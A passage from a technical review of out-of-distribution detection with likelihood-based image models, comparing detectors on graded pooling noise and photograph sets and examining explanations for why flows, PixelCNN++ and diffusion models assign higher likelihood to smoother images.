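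**Ratio to a general model.** This score has the same form, log p(x) − log p_g(x), but p_g is trained on a broader collection of images. Osada and colleagues trained it on TinyImageNet, which is also one of their OOD test sets.

**WAIC.** The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion uses an ensemble, five flows in this case. Its score is the average log-likelihood across the ensemble minus the variance:

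$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] - \mathrm{Var}[\log p(x)]$$

The idea is that separately trained models will agree about ID images and disagree about foreign ones, so disagreement lowers the score.

**Gaussian mixture.** Osada and colleagues' own method reduces each image to two numbers, its complexity C(x) and its latent log-likelihood log p(z), without the Jacobian term. They fit a mixture of three two-dimensional Gaussians to these pairs for 1,024 training images and score a new image by its log density under the mixture:

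$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{3} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\bigl((C(x), \log p(z)) \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k\bigr)$$

Here π_k, μ_k and Σ_k are the weight, mean and covariance of each component. A low value means OOD. An image can score low because it is too simple, too complex, or has an unusual combination of the two numbers.

### What the corrections do with graded noise

Each test compared 1,024 OOD images with 1,024 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Osada and colleagues treat an AUROC of at least 60% as successful detection. They ran their mixture on Glow, ResFlow and iResNet, an earlier relative of ResFlow. The AUROCs for pooling noise, in per cent, were:

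| Score | Noise-1 | Noise-2 | Noise-4 | Noise-8 | Noise-16 | Noise-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent typicality | 100 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 99.97 |
| Complexity correction | 97.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio to background model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 11.8 |
| Ratio to general model | 100 | 73.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| WAIC | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
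| Mixture, Glow | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture, ResFlow | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 99.96 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture, iResNet | 100 | 99.9 | 10.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

The same detectors had these AUROCs on ordinary image collections, where the last three columns are scene categories from a collection called LSUN:

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | TinyImageNet | Bedrooms | Living rooms | Towers |
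|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent typicality | 47.9 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
| Complexity correction | 94.1 | 52.8 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 36.1 | 61.4 |
| Ratio to background model | 54.2 | 65.7 | 38.3 | 34.6 | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| Ratio to general model | 75.1 | 94.1 | 81.4 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| WAIC | 74.8 | 34.0 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Mixture, Glow | 91.5 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
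| Mixture, ResFlow | 93.5 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Mixture, iResNet | 87.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 80.5 |

With 1,024 images in each set, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 1.3 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain most of these gaps. It is unknown how much the gaps would change if the flows were retrained.

The typicality test gives the strongest reason to use a graded series. Tested only on raw noise and flat colour, it would have scored AUROCs of 100% and 99.97%, but it drops to 57.3% at Noise-2 and 36.9% at Noise-4, then recovers to 91.7% at Noise-8. Osada and colleagues found that latent vectors get shorter as images get simpler. Raw noise lies far outside the shell at 55.4 and Noise-16 lies inside it, so the series must cross the shell between them, and images near the crossing pass as typical. An AUROC below 50% means that Noise-4 images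 tend to lie even closer to the shell than CIFAR-10's own test photographs. SVHN images also lie close to the shell.

The crossing point depends on the training data. For a flow trained on SVHN, whose images are simpler, the typicality test scores 100% at Noise-2 and 99.98% at Noise-4, but only 78.3% at Noise-8 and 81.7% at Noise-16. A pooling size chosen because it was hard for one model may be easy for another. Results also depend on the choice of flow. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, Kim and Yoon got only 2.3% for SVHN from a test of latent length, compared with the 47.9% here.

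A related test measures how far an image's log-likelihood lies from the training average, in either direction, without using the latent vector. It improves detection of SVHN but worsens detection of CelebA. Serrà and colleagues got 84.5% on SVHN and 45.8% on CelebA with Glow, Kim and Yoon got 88.7% and 36.3% with ResFlow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 79.0% and 42.1%. CelebA faces have likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so checking both tails doesn't help detect them.

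The complexity correction shows the opposite pattern to the typicality test. It detects every kind of pooling noise, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%, but scores only 36% on TinyImageNet and on living rooms. When Osada and colleagues trained on SVHN instead, the correction scored 100% on all six noise sets and between 4% and 22% on every photograph set. A detector can therefore identify pooling noise perfectly and still usually rate out-of-distribution photographs as more in-distribution than images that really are.

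However, Serrà and colleagues got higher scores with the same compressor and a Glow model trained on the same photographs. Their scores were 87.5% for TinyImageNet and 70.1% for CelebA, compared with 36.0% and 52.8% for Osada and colleagues. The gap might come from differences in training or in how each group shrank the larger images to 32×32. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with CIFAR-10 and CelebA in which the AUROC fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when the researchers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. File headers can't explain the gap, because adding a constant to every image's size leaves the ranking unchanged.

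The results depend on the compressor. On SVHN, Serrà and colleagues' score with Glow reached 97.4% with JPEG2000, 95.0% with FLIF and 78.7% with PNG. Both 2026 papers used PNG and got similar results to that PNG figure, 78.2% and 79.4%. The range is wider for a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, from 99.7% with FLIF to 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. Osada and colleagues also used JPEG2000 for that pair and got a similar result, 52.5%.

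The ratio to a background model fails on every kind of pooling noise. On raw noise, Osada and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.8% and offer no explanation. This is puzzling because the background model learned from noisy photographs, so one would expect it to give raw noise a higher likelihood than the main model does, making the ratio low and the AUROC high. For SVHN they got 54.2%, whereas Kim and Yoon got 85.1% with their own version, and the method's inventors had reported 91.2%.

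WAIC detects all the noise but scores 34.0% on CelebA. Its results vary widely between papers. Its inventors reported 100% for SVHN and 99.7% for CelebA with models trained on CIFAR-10, while Bomatter and colleagues trained five continuous flows and got 33.2% and 45.0%. The variance across their models was no larger for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so WAIC's variance correction could not help. They suspect that their flows give more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. Osada and colleagues used a more varied ensemble, which included a background model and a version of Glow with a constant Jacobian term.

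Among the older methods, only the ratio to a general model scores above 60% on every test set. Its TinyImageNet result is not a fair test, because the general model was trained on images from that collection. Its lowest score on noise is 73.5%, on Noise-2.

### One failure of the mixture

Osada and colleagues' mixture can detect all the OOD sets they used when it is built with Glow, but with iResNet it scores 10.8% at Noise-4, far below their own threshold of 60%. They write that the mixture can detect every set, and they don't discuss this result. The low score isn't an isolated misprint, because their separate table of precision–recall results gives 32.6% for the same test, and the lowest possible value for two equally large sets is about 31%. They mention another failure, on photographs of towers, for the ResFlow version trained on SVHN.

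An AUROC of 10.8% means that the mixture gives most Noise-4 images a higher density than it gives typical CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise images' complexity and latent log-likelihood must therefore fall near the middle of the CIFAR-10 cloud, where the mixture's density is highest, while most photographs lie further out. Images with the same κ probably have very similar values of both, so the detector tends to flag or miss nearly all the images in a set of pooling noise. That would explain why so many entries in the noise table are close to 0% or 100% while the results for photographs are more moderate.

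Reversing the score would not help, because the other five noise sets have low densities and would then pass as in-distribution. The failure is also limited to one pooling size, with AUROC above 99% at the neighboring sizes, Noise-2 and Noise-8. A test with only one or two pooling sizes could easily have missed it.

Kim and Yoon had less success with the mixture on photographs. Their version, on ResFlow, scored 89.2% for SVHN, close to the 93.5% in the table, but only 40.5% for CelebA instead of 99.9%. They used PNG instead of JPEG2000 and trained their own ResFlow, whereas Osada and colleagues downloaded a trained one. Either difference could have affected the scores, as could resizing. Until someone varies these one at a time, the 99.9% for CelebA is best treated as a result for one set-up.

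### Larger images

Osada and colleagues repeated three of the tests on 224×224 images with a Glow model trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

| Pooling size | Latent typicality | Complexity correction | Mixture, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 74.4 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 61.8 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 32 | 89.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
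| 64 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 128 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |
| 224 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

Noise-4 is again the hardest set, this time for all three detectors. Its images are now a 56×56 grid of squares instead of 8×8, so the pixel size of the squares seems to matter more than their number. This fits an explanation based on complexity, because entropy per dimension also depends on κ, not on image size.

The typicality test is weak at Noise-4 and Noise-16 but near-perfect between them. If the latent vector got steadily shorter as κ increased, it would cross the shell only once. In this model its length probably falls and then rises again, so the simpler explanation for the small images does not apply here.

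The amount of training may partly explain this. The ImageNet model ran for 99,100 steps with 8 images per step, or about 793,000 images, which is less than one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 11.5 million images, or about 230 passes through its training set. Osada and colleagues used only pooling noise as OOD data at this size, so their results don't show whether any of the three detectors can tell ImageNet photographs from other photographs.

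### A baseline that appears to be reversed

None of the tables so far includes plain likelihood. Osada and colleagues report it over the pooling series only for PixelCNN++, as a baseline for a version of their mixture, and their figures run in the opposite direction from everyone else's. The table compares them with Serrà and colleagues' PixelCNN++ results. The middle column gives the AUROC that would result from flipping the sign of the score. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10.

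| OOD set | Osada and colleagues | The same, sign flipped | Serrà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.4 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| CelebA | 14.4 | 85.6 | 62.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 23.2 | 76.8 | 64.2 |
| Noise-2 | 0.03 | 99.97 | – |
| Noise-4 | 36.5 | 63.5 | – |
| Noise-8 | 98.9 | 1.1 | – |
| Noise-16 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Noise-32 | 100 | 0 | 0.6 (Constant) |

Taken at face value, the first column means flat grey images get low likelihoods and fine-grained noise gets high ones. Flipping the sign puts every comparable entry on the same side of 50% as Serrà and colleagues' result.

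Other evidence points to a reversed sign. Umapathi and colleagues found that PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, and Osada and colleagues cite that pattern as the problem to be solved. Osada and colleagues also write that PixelCNN++, much like flows with a constant Jacobian term, gives simpler images higher likelihoods. For PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN, they report an AUROC of 1.9% on CIFAR-10, a pair that is easy for other density models; flipping the sign would make it 98.1%.

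A difference in architecture probably doesn't explain the reversal, because both groups point to the same public implementation of PixelCNN++. Code for training such models normally outputs a loss, the negative log-likelihood, and using it as the likelihood would produce this reversal. But Osada and colleagues link only to other people's model code, not to the script that computed their AUROCs, so this explanation is a guess. Their precision–recall table shows the same reversal, which suggests that the error, if it is one, is in the scores rather than the typesetting.

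The mixture's own results should not change, since reversing the sign of one of its two inputs only reflects the points, but its comparison with the baseline changes considerably. Osada and colleagues describe the mixture as a significant improvement on plain PixelCNN++ likelihood, partly because it raises CelebA from 14.4% to 75.7%. With the sign flipped, plain likelihood scores 85.6% on CelebA and beats the mixture on four of the six photograph sets. The mixture would still be far better on SVHN (95.3% against 16.6%) and on pooling noise from Noise-4 upwards, and slightly better on towers.

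If the flipped figures are right, they also cover the range between raw noise and flat colour that Serrà and colleagues did not. By these figures, plain likelihood detects nearly all of Noise-2, scores only 63.5% on Noise-4 and gets almost everything wrong from Noise-8 onwards. The likelihoods of Noise-4 would then overlap with those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so a test that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods would probably do poorly on Noise-4 too.

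### Detection methods from 2026

Kim and Yoon change the image before scoring it. They keep a bank of feature vectors for the training images, computed by a ResNet-152 classifier that had already learned from ImageNet. For each test image they find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its feature vector and any in the bank, and add Gaussian noise according to

$$x' = x + \mathcal{N}\bigl(0,\ ((1-\lambda)\,\alpha)^2 I\bigr)$$

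with α = 0.4. ResFlow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 10 grey levels, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets about 41. Unfamiliar images become more complex, which pushes their likelihood down.

In a preliminary experiment, Kim and Yoon added noise to SVHN images only. The AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Glow model rose to nearly 100% once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, which is only roughly 2.5 grey levels.

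With the full method and models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rises from 2.6% to 99.1% for SVHN and from 63.5% to 98.3% for CelebA. But λ alone, with no density model, gets 99.5% and 98.9%. A variant that computes the likelihood of pure noise instead of the test image, with the noise strength depending on λ, gets 99.4% on SVHN. Nearly all the detection therefore comes from the ImageNet classifier.

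Kim and Yoon tried to show that the density model contributes. They replaced λ with artificial values that separate ID from OOD at only about 76%, and their method then reached 78% to 82%. However, the flow in this test was trained on SVHN, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and CelebA. Plain ResFlow likelihood already scores above 99% on all three, so adding the artificial values made detection worse.

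Bomatter and colleagues also use the latent vector, but examine more than its length. A vector of 3,072 coordinates, each either +1 or −1, has a length of exactly √3,072, so it gets a perfect score on the typicality test even though it is clearly not a draw from a Gaussian. Their method, SITN (short for "Signal in the Noise"), treats the coordinates of one latent vector as 3,072 separate samples and runs two checks on them.

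One is the Anderson–Darling test, which sorts the coordinates and measures how far their distribution departs from a standard normal curve. The other looks for patterns among the coordinates. It computes the power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and divides the standard deviation of the spectrum by its mean. The ratio is about 1 for independent Gaussian noise and larger if some frequencies dominate. Each statistic is then converted to a rank among ID validation images, and the larger rank is the score:

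$$S(x) = \max\bigl(\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}}),\ \hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}(S_{\mathrm{CV}})\bigr)$$

Here F̂ is the share of validation images whose statistic is no larger than the test image's. The method uses no OOD data, and a second batch of validation images is enough to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, SITN has an AUROC of 94.6% for SVHN and 67.1% for CelebA, compared with 10.5% and 49.6% for plain likelihood. The CelebA result is modest compared with Kim and Yoon's, but SITN doesn't use a classifier trained on a million labelled photographs.

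Neither group tested pooling noise. Kim and Yoon's closest test used plain Glow likelihood to score pure Gaussian noise images of increasing strength. The AUROC rose towards 100% as the noise got stronger, and it rose earlier for models trained on SVHN or CelebA than for models trained on CIFAR-10. These images vary in contrast but contain no squares or other spatial structure. Kim and Yoon did not run their full method on them.

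Bomatter and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. SITN averaged 85% across them, compared with 59% for plain likelihood. Several of the corruptions change properties that also vary along the pooling series:

| Corruption | Plain likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 91 |
| Pixelation | 61 | 95 |
| Gaussian blur | 20 | 75 |
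| Reduced contrast | 19 | 60 |

Blurring photographs or lowering their contrast raised their likelihood, as the earlier experiments would suggest. Pixelation, the alteration most similar to pooling, lowered it slightly, which doesn't fit a simple rule that less detail means higher likelihood.

SITN would probably reject coarse pooling noise, because Bomatter and colleagues found that large patches of constant colour remain visible in the latent vector and make the image fail the Anderson–Darling test. They consider this a fault, since it also happens with CIFAR-10 photographs that have plain backgrounds. Noise-2 and Noise-4 would be more informative tests, because latent length alone failed on them and their squares are too small to count as large patches.

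## Why do density models often prefer smoother images?

A model of two pixels is enough to produce the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, measured from their average and scaled so that each has a variance of 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so let their correlation be 0.9. A Gaussian model then has the log density

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\, x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

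The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is a squared distance from the average that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. It is 20 for (1, −1), a bright pixel next to a dark one. For (1, 1), two equally bright pixels, it is about 1.05, and for (0, 0), two average pixels, it is 0. The individual pixels are equally far from average in (1, −1) and (1, 1), but the density at (1, 1) is about 13,000 times higher. These densities are correct if the data follow this Gaussian.

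If the two pixels are instead independent noise with variance 1, the squared distance averages 10.5, compared with 2 for pairs drawn from the Gaussian itself. Copying one full-contrast noise value to both pixels removes the difference between them and cuts the average tenfold, to 1.05. Pooling also removes the difference, but it sets both pixels to their mean, which has lower contrast, and this roughly halves the average to 0.53.

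Much the same happens in a full image. Photographs vary a lot in coarse ways, such as a light top half and a dark bottom half, and much less from one pixel to the next. Raw noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, so it contains far more fine variation than photographs do. Pooling with κ = 8 leaves variation in only 48 directions, and that variation is coarse except at the edges between squares.

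A single Gaussian still can't explain the size of the effect. Its peak log-density is only half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension higher than that of a typical sample, whereas PixelCNN++ scored flat colours 1.96 units per dimension higher than CIFAR-10 photographs. One likely reason is that a Gaussian predicts each pixel with the same spread regardless of the earlier pixels. After a long run of identical pixels, PixelCNN++ can narrow its prediction and assign very high probability to the rest of a flat image.

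### Code length

The lower limit that entropy sets on average compressed size comes from Shannon's source coding theorem. For images x drawn from a distribution P,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log_2 P(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[L(x)]$$

Osada and colleagues interpret this as support for the link between simplicity and likelihood. An efficient code compresses probable images into small files. Simple images also compress into small files, so they should be probable.

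The last step does not follow, because the theorem applies to codes designed for P, and JPEG2000 is a general-purpose format. Suppose a broken camera produces only static, with every possible image equally likely. The correct model assigns a flat grey image 8 bits per dimension, the same as any other image, while JPEG2000 shrinks it to almost nothing. Compressed size tracks likelihood only when the compressor and the model rely on the same regularities, chiefly that neighbouring pixels are alike. The correlation that Serrà and colleagues measured is real, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

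The theorem does settle one end of the pooling series. The same limit applies to a model's average negative log-likelihood, so raw noise costs at least 8 bits per dimension under every model. Glow spends 3.35 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so it has to rank raw noise below them on average. The minimum is only 1.81 bits for Noise-2 and 0.39 for Noise-4, which leaves a model free to rank either set above or below photographs. Why the likelihood passes that of photographs as κ grows is a question about particular models. (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* uses entropy to derive lower bounds on how far its added noise shifts the expected log-likelihood gap in favour of ID images.)

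### Variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the variance of the data. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, describe their analysis as a local second-order expansion around the data mean. If an ID set and an OOD set have the same mean x₀, such an expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(H(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}-\Sigma_{\text{ID}})\bigr)$$

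where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, and the two Σs are the covariance matrices of the sets. If the log density falls away from the mean in every direction, an OOD set that varies less than the ID set in every direction gets the higher average likelihood. In the two-pixel model H is exactly −Σ⁻¹.

The direction of the variance matters more than its amount. Each channel value has the same variance in the Constant set as in raw noise, yet PixelCNN++ assigned much higher likelihoods to the Constant images. This result is compatible with the full formula, because the two sets have different covariances between pixels, but not with the shorthand that low-variance data get high likelihoods.

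Osada and colleagues also object that the analysis implicitly assumes a flow's latent density and its Jacobian term stay consistent across datasets, when both differed considerably in their measurements. The approximation should get worse far from the mean, where saturated flat colours lie.

### Typical sets

The mean of a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian has a density e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample, but it lies far outside the typical set. A perfect density model could therefore give a flat grey image a very high density and still never generate one. On this view, the problem is using density to detect OOD images, and a detector should instead check whether an image falls in the typical set.

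Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this view. The view requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to give SVHN images a positive density, which would mean that enough samples of animals and vehicles would eventually include a house number. If the distributions overlapped this way, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could separate them better than the correct one.

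They demonstrate the second point by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow was a worse density model than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it was better at separating the first Glow's samples from CelebA, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%.

They also consider the boundary of the typical set arbitrary. In long sequences where each entry has a 75% probability of being 1, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but it isn't typical because typical sequences contain about 75% ones. Replacing a typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable but excludes an ordinary sequence.

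The example shows that the typical set isn't the only small set with high probability. It is harder to settle whether the true distribution could produce SVHN images, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption of no overlap is untestable. The assumption seems safe enough for pooling noise, since it is hard to imagine a photograph of a horse or a lorry that consists of 16 flat squares.

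### Errors in the model

If the true density of these images is zero, assigning them a high likelihood is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues show that the mistake can be small. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 images outside that set. Each outside image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each genuine one 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the outside images rank higher. The negative log-likelihood on genuine images rises only from 13.82 to 13.83.

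Pooling noise is a far more extreme case. Glow assigns a typical CIFAR-10 photograph a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰³⁰⁰, and there are only about 2¹⁰ likely Noise-32 images. If Glow spread a total probability of just 2⁻¹⁰²⁹⁰ evenly over those images, each would be as likely as a photograph. Nobody could detect an error that small from generated samples or the average test likelihood.

Counting shows that such an error carries almost no penalty, but it doesn't explain why models favour smooth images in particular. A model could favour a thousand particular images of static with just as little penalty. Zhang and colleagues suspect a combination of architecture and training objective. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving a training image too little probability but barely penalises it for placing small amounts of probability elsewhere, so the learned distributions tend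 to be too wide.

They also report that Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) trained a flow to lower the density of OOD images directly. Zhang's group did the same with PixelCNN++, and the likelihoods of ID images stayed high. These architectures can therefore represent a better ranking of ID and OOD images, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

### Local features and architecture

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) offer a reason why the errors favour smooth images. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and they learn relationships between nearby pixels that hold in any collection of photographs. These relationships account for most of the likelihood. SVHN is smoother than CIFAR-10, so it gets a higher likelihood whether the model was trained on SVHN or CIFAR-10.

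To test this, they compared each pixel with the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood and estimated how common each difference was. Adding up the logarithms of these frequencies over an image gave a crude local likelihood, whose rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83. For a small Glow trained only on 8×8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95. Full Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection called 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models.

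In a further experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated local texture from content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result mostly looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood under Glow correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. Pooling noise has random content throughout the series, and pooling shifts its amplitude from high to low frequencies, so the series varies the property that Glow's likelihood follows more closely.

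Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of contributions from three image scales, and the two finer scales dominate the total. When Schirrmeister's team held the coarsest latent values fixed and adjusted the others to maximise the likelihood, the images kept their global shapes but their fine structure blurred. The coarsest scale alone detected SVHN with an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 8.8% for the whole likelihood.

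Convolution strengthens this bias but can't be its only source. Replacing Glow's convolutional blocks with fully connected ones raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 15% to 81%, although the model got worse, going from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. But for colour photographs, a fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 still ranked images much like the convolutional one, with a correlation of 0.86.

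Kirichenko and colleagues point instead to a flow's coupling layers, which use one part of the image to predict how to shift and scale the rest. As Osada and colleagues summarise the argument, this prediction is easier in smooth regions, so images with large smooth regions get higher likelihoods. PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers but shows the same bias, so these layers can't be a general explanation either.

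Lu and colleagues extend the comparison to iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image as a sequence of pixels without convolutions. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by estimated density, then ranked them from simplest to most complex by JPEG size. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT.

They then retrained models on a single photograph, the one the original models had given the lowest density. The new rankings still correlated with the old ones, at about 0.95 for iGPT and between 0.84 and 0.89 for Glow. The bias therefore doesn't require many smooth training pictures. This fits the local-feature account well, because even a busy photograph contains about a thousand pixels that mostly resemble their neighbours. Training on one image of static, which lacks that regularity, would be a more telling test.

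### Osada and colleagues' hypothesis

Osada and colleagues attribute the preference for smoother images to a flow's latent space. They use a bound to argue that the flow must map simple images to dense regions of that space.

Take the latent vector z of an image x, and draw a random point z′ from a small region A around z, with x′ as the corresponding image. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant, which means that within A the distance between two latent vectors is at most L times the distance between their images. If z′ is at least ε away from z, x′ must be at least ε/L away from x. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

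$$P(\lVert z'-z\rVert\ge\varepsilon)\le P\!\left(\lVert x'-x\rVert^2\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\right)\le\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

Write B for the ball of radius ε around z, so that the left-hand side is 1 − P(B). The remaining step is an assumed link between the average squared error on the right and the complexity C(x) of the image:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\bigl(1-P(B)\bigr)\le\mathbb{E}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2= C_1\exp(C(x))$$

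where C₁ is a constant. A simpler image has a smaller right-hand side, so the left-hand side must be small too. Osada and colleagues conclude that P(B) must be large and that z must therefore lie where the latent density is high, near the origin for a Gaussian.

But a large L also makes the left-hand side small. Suppose ε = 1 and the right-hand side is 0.01. If L = 1, P(B) must be at least 0.99, but if L = 10, any value of P(B) satisfies the bound. The paper says that L grows as images get simpler, and uses this to explain why the Jacobian term rises. It also says that iResNet and ResFlow keep the Lipschitz constant below 1, which would rule out this alternative. But the limit applies to the branch g in each layer x + g(x), so a layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 2, and a stack of layers by much more.

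P(B) is also a poor measure of latent density. In the derivation, points are drawn from the small region A, where a Gaussian is nearly constant, so P(B) depends mainly on the relative sizes of B and A. If P(B) instead meant the probability under the whole latent Gaussian, it would be below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ for a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, even one centered at the origin. The factor 1 − P(B) would then be practically 1 everywhere, and only L could vary with complexity.

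The evidence linking error to complexity comes from six source images, one for each pooling size from 1 to 32. For two Glow models and three ball sizes, Osada and colleagues drew 1,024 latent vectors from a ball around each image's latent vector, decoded them, and measured the squared difference from the source. The logarithm of the error rose roughly linearly with JPEG2000 complexity.

(They also derive a version of the link by assuming that the decoded images follow a Gaussian. It gives an upper limit that grows as exp(2C) instead of a proportionality to exp(C).)

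Six noise images can't show that the link holds for photographs, and square size and contrast change together across the six. If a fixed-size step in latent space barely changes a simple image, the flow is stretching the space around that image. The measurement therefore suggests that L is large for simple images, not that their latent vectors lie in a dense region.

The observation behind the hypothesis is much better supported than the derivation. Osada and colleagues tested Glow, iResNet, ResFlow, CV-Glow (a Glow with the same Jacobian determinant for every image) and IDF (a flow on integers with no volume change). In all five, the latent vector got shorter as images got simpler, both for pooling noise and for manipulated CIFAR-10 photographs. The Jacobian term also rose in the three flows where it can vary. Since the photographs gave the same result as the noise, the drift towards grey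 is probably not the main cause.

The two-pixel Gaussian produces the same pattern without the bound. A linear flow that maps its samples to a standard Gaussian sends (1, −1) to a point 4.5 from the origin, (1, 1) to a point 1.03 away, and (0, 0) to the origin. Because the map is linear, the decoding error is the same around all three points. Smooth inputs can therefore end up near the origin even when the decoding error does not depend on complexity.

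The paper's proposed root cause, a concentrated latent distribution, cannot be correct either. Passing each Gaussian latent coordinate through the normal cumulative distribution function gives a flow with a uniform latent density. The Jacobian term changes to compensate, so p(x) stays exactly the same for every image and the preference for smooth images remains.

The hypothesis offers an explanation for why the latent typicality test fails in the middle of the series. Osada and colleagues suppose that a flow tends to map unfamiliar images outside the typical shell, which lies about 55.4 from the origin, but that simplicity moves them back towards the origin. For the CIFAR-10 Glow, the two effects happen to cancel around Noise-4, so those images land on the shell, as SVHN images do for the same reason.

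The account is hard to refute because nobody can measure how long a latent vector would have been without the pull. It requires only that the length start above 55.4 and end below it, which also happens in the Gaussian picture. Neither version predicts the ImageNet model's results, which suggest that the length crosses the shell more than once.

### Diffusion models and rectified flows

The bias also appears in newer models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its likelihood can be computed or bounded from the denoising process. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

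*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. The images found were blurry or cartoon-like, although the training sets contained no cartoons. The models' density estimates also correlated with compressed file size.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, suggest that the preference for smoother images arises because a network can more easily separate a small amount of noise from fine detail when the image has little detail of its own. A model trained on FashionMNIST had lower error on the simpler MNIST digits than on clothing images at low noise levels, but higher error on the digits at high noise levels. This resembles the split between fine and coarse scales in Glow.

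The paper's CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. A plot shows lower errors for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 at all noise levels, which should make SVHN look more in-distribution, yet the total error detects SVHN as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 94.1%. The total gives more weight to high noise levels, but that can't explain the result, because SVHN's errors are lower at every level. A reversed sign in the score would explain the discrepancy, but the paper contains no other evidence of one.

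Rectified flow, the method behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, learns to turn noise into images along nearly straight paths. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, trained such a model on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and estimated the likelihoods of the other half. Visibly simpler images with smaller compressed sizes received the highest likelihoods. They show this with example images but report no correlation for the likelihood itself, so it is weaker evidence than the rankings for Glow or PixelCNN++.

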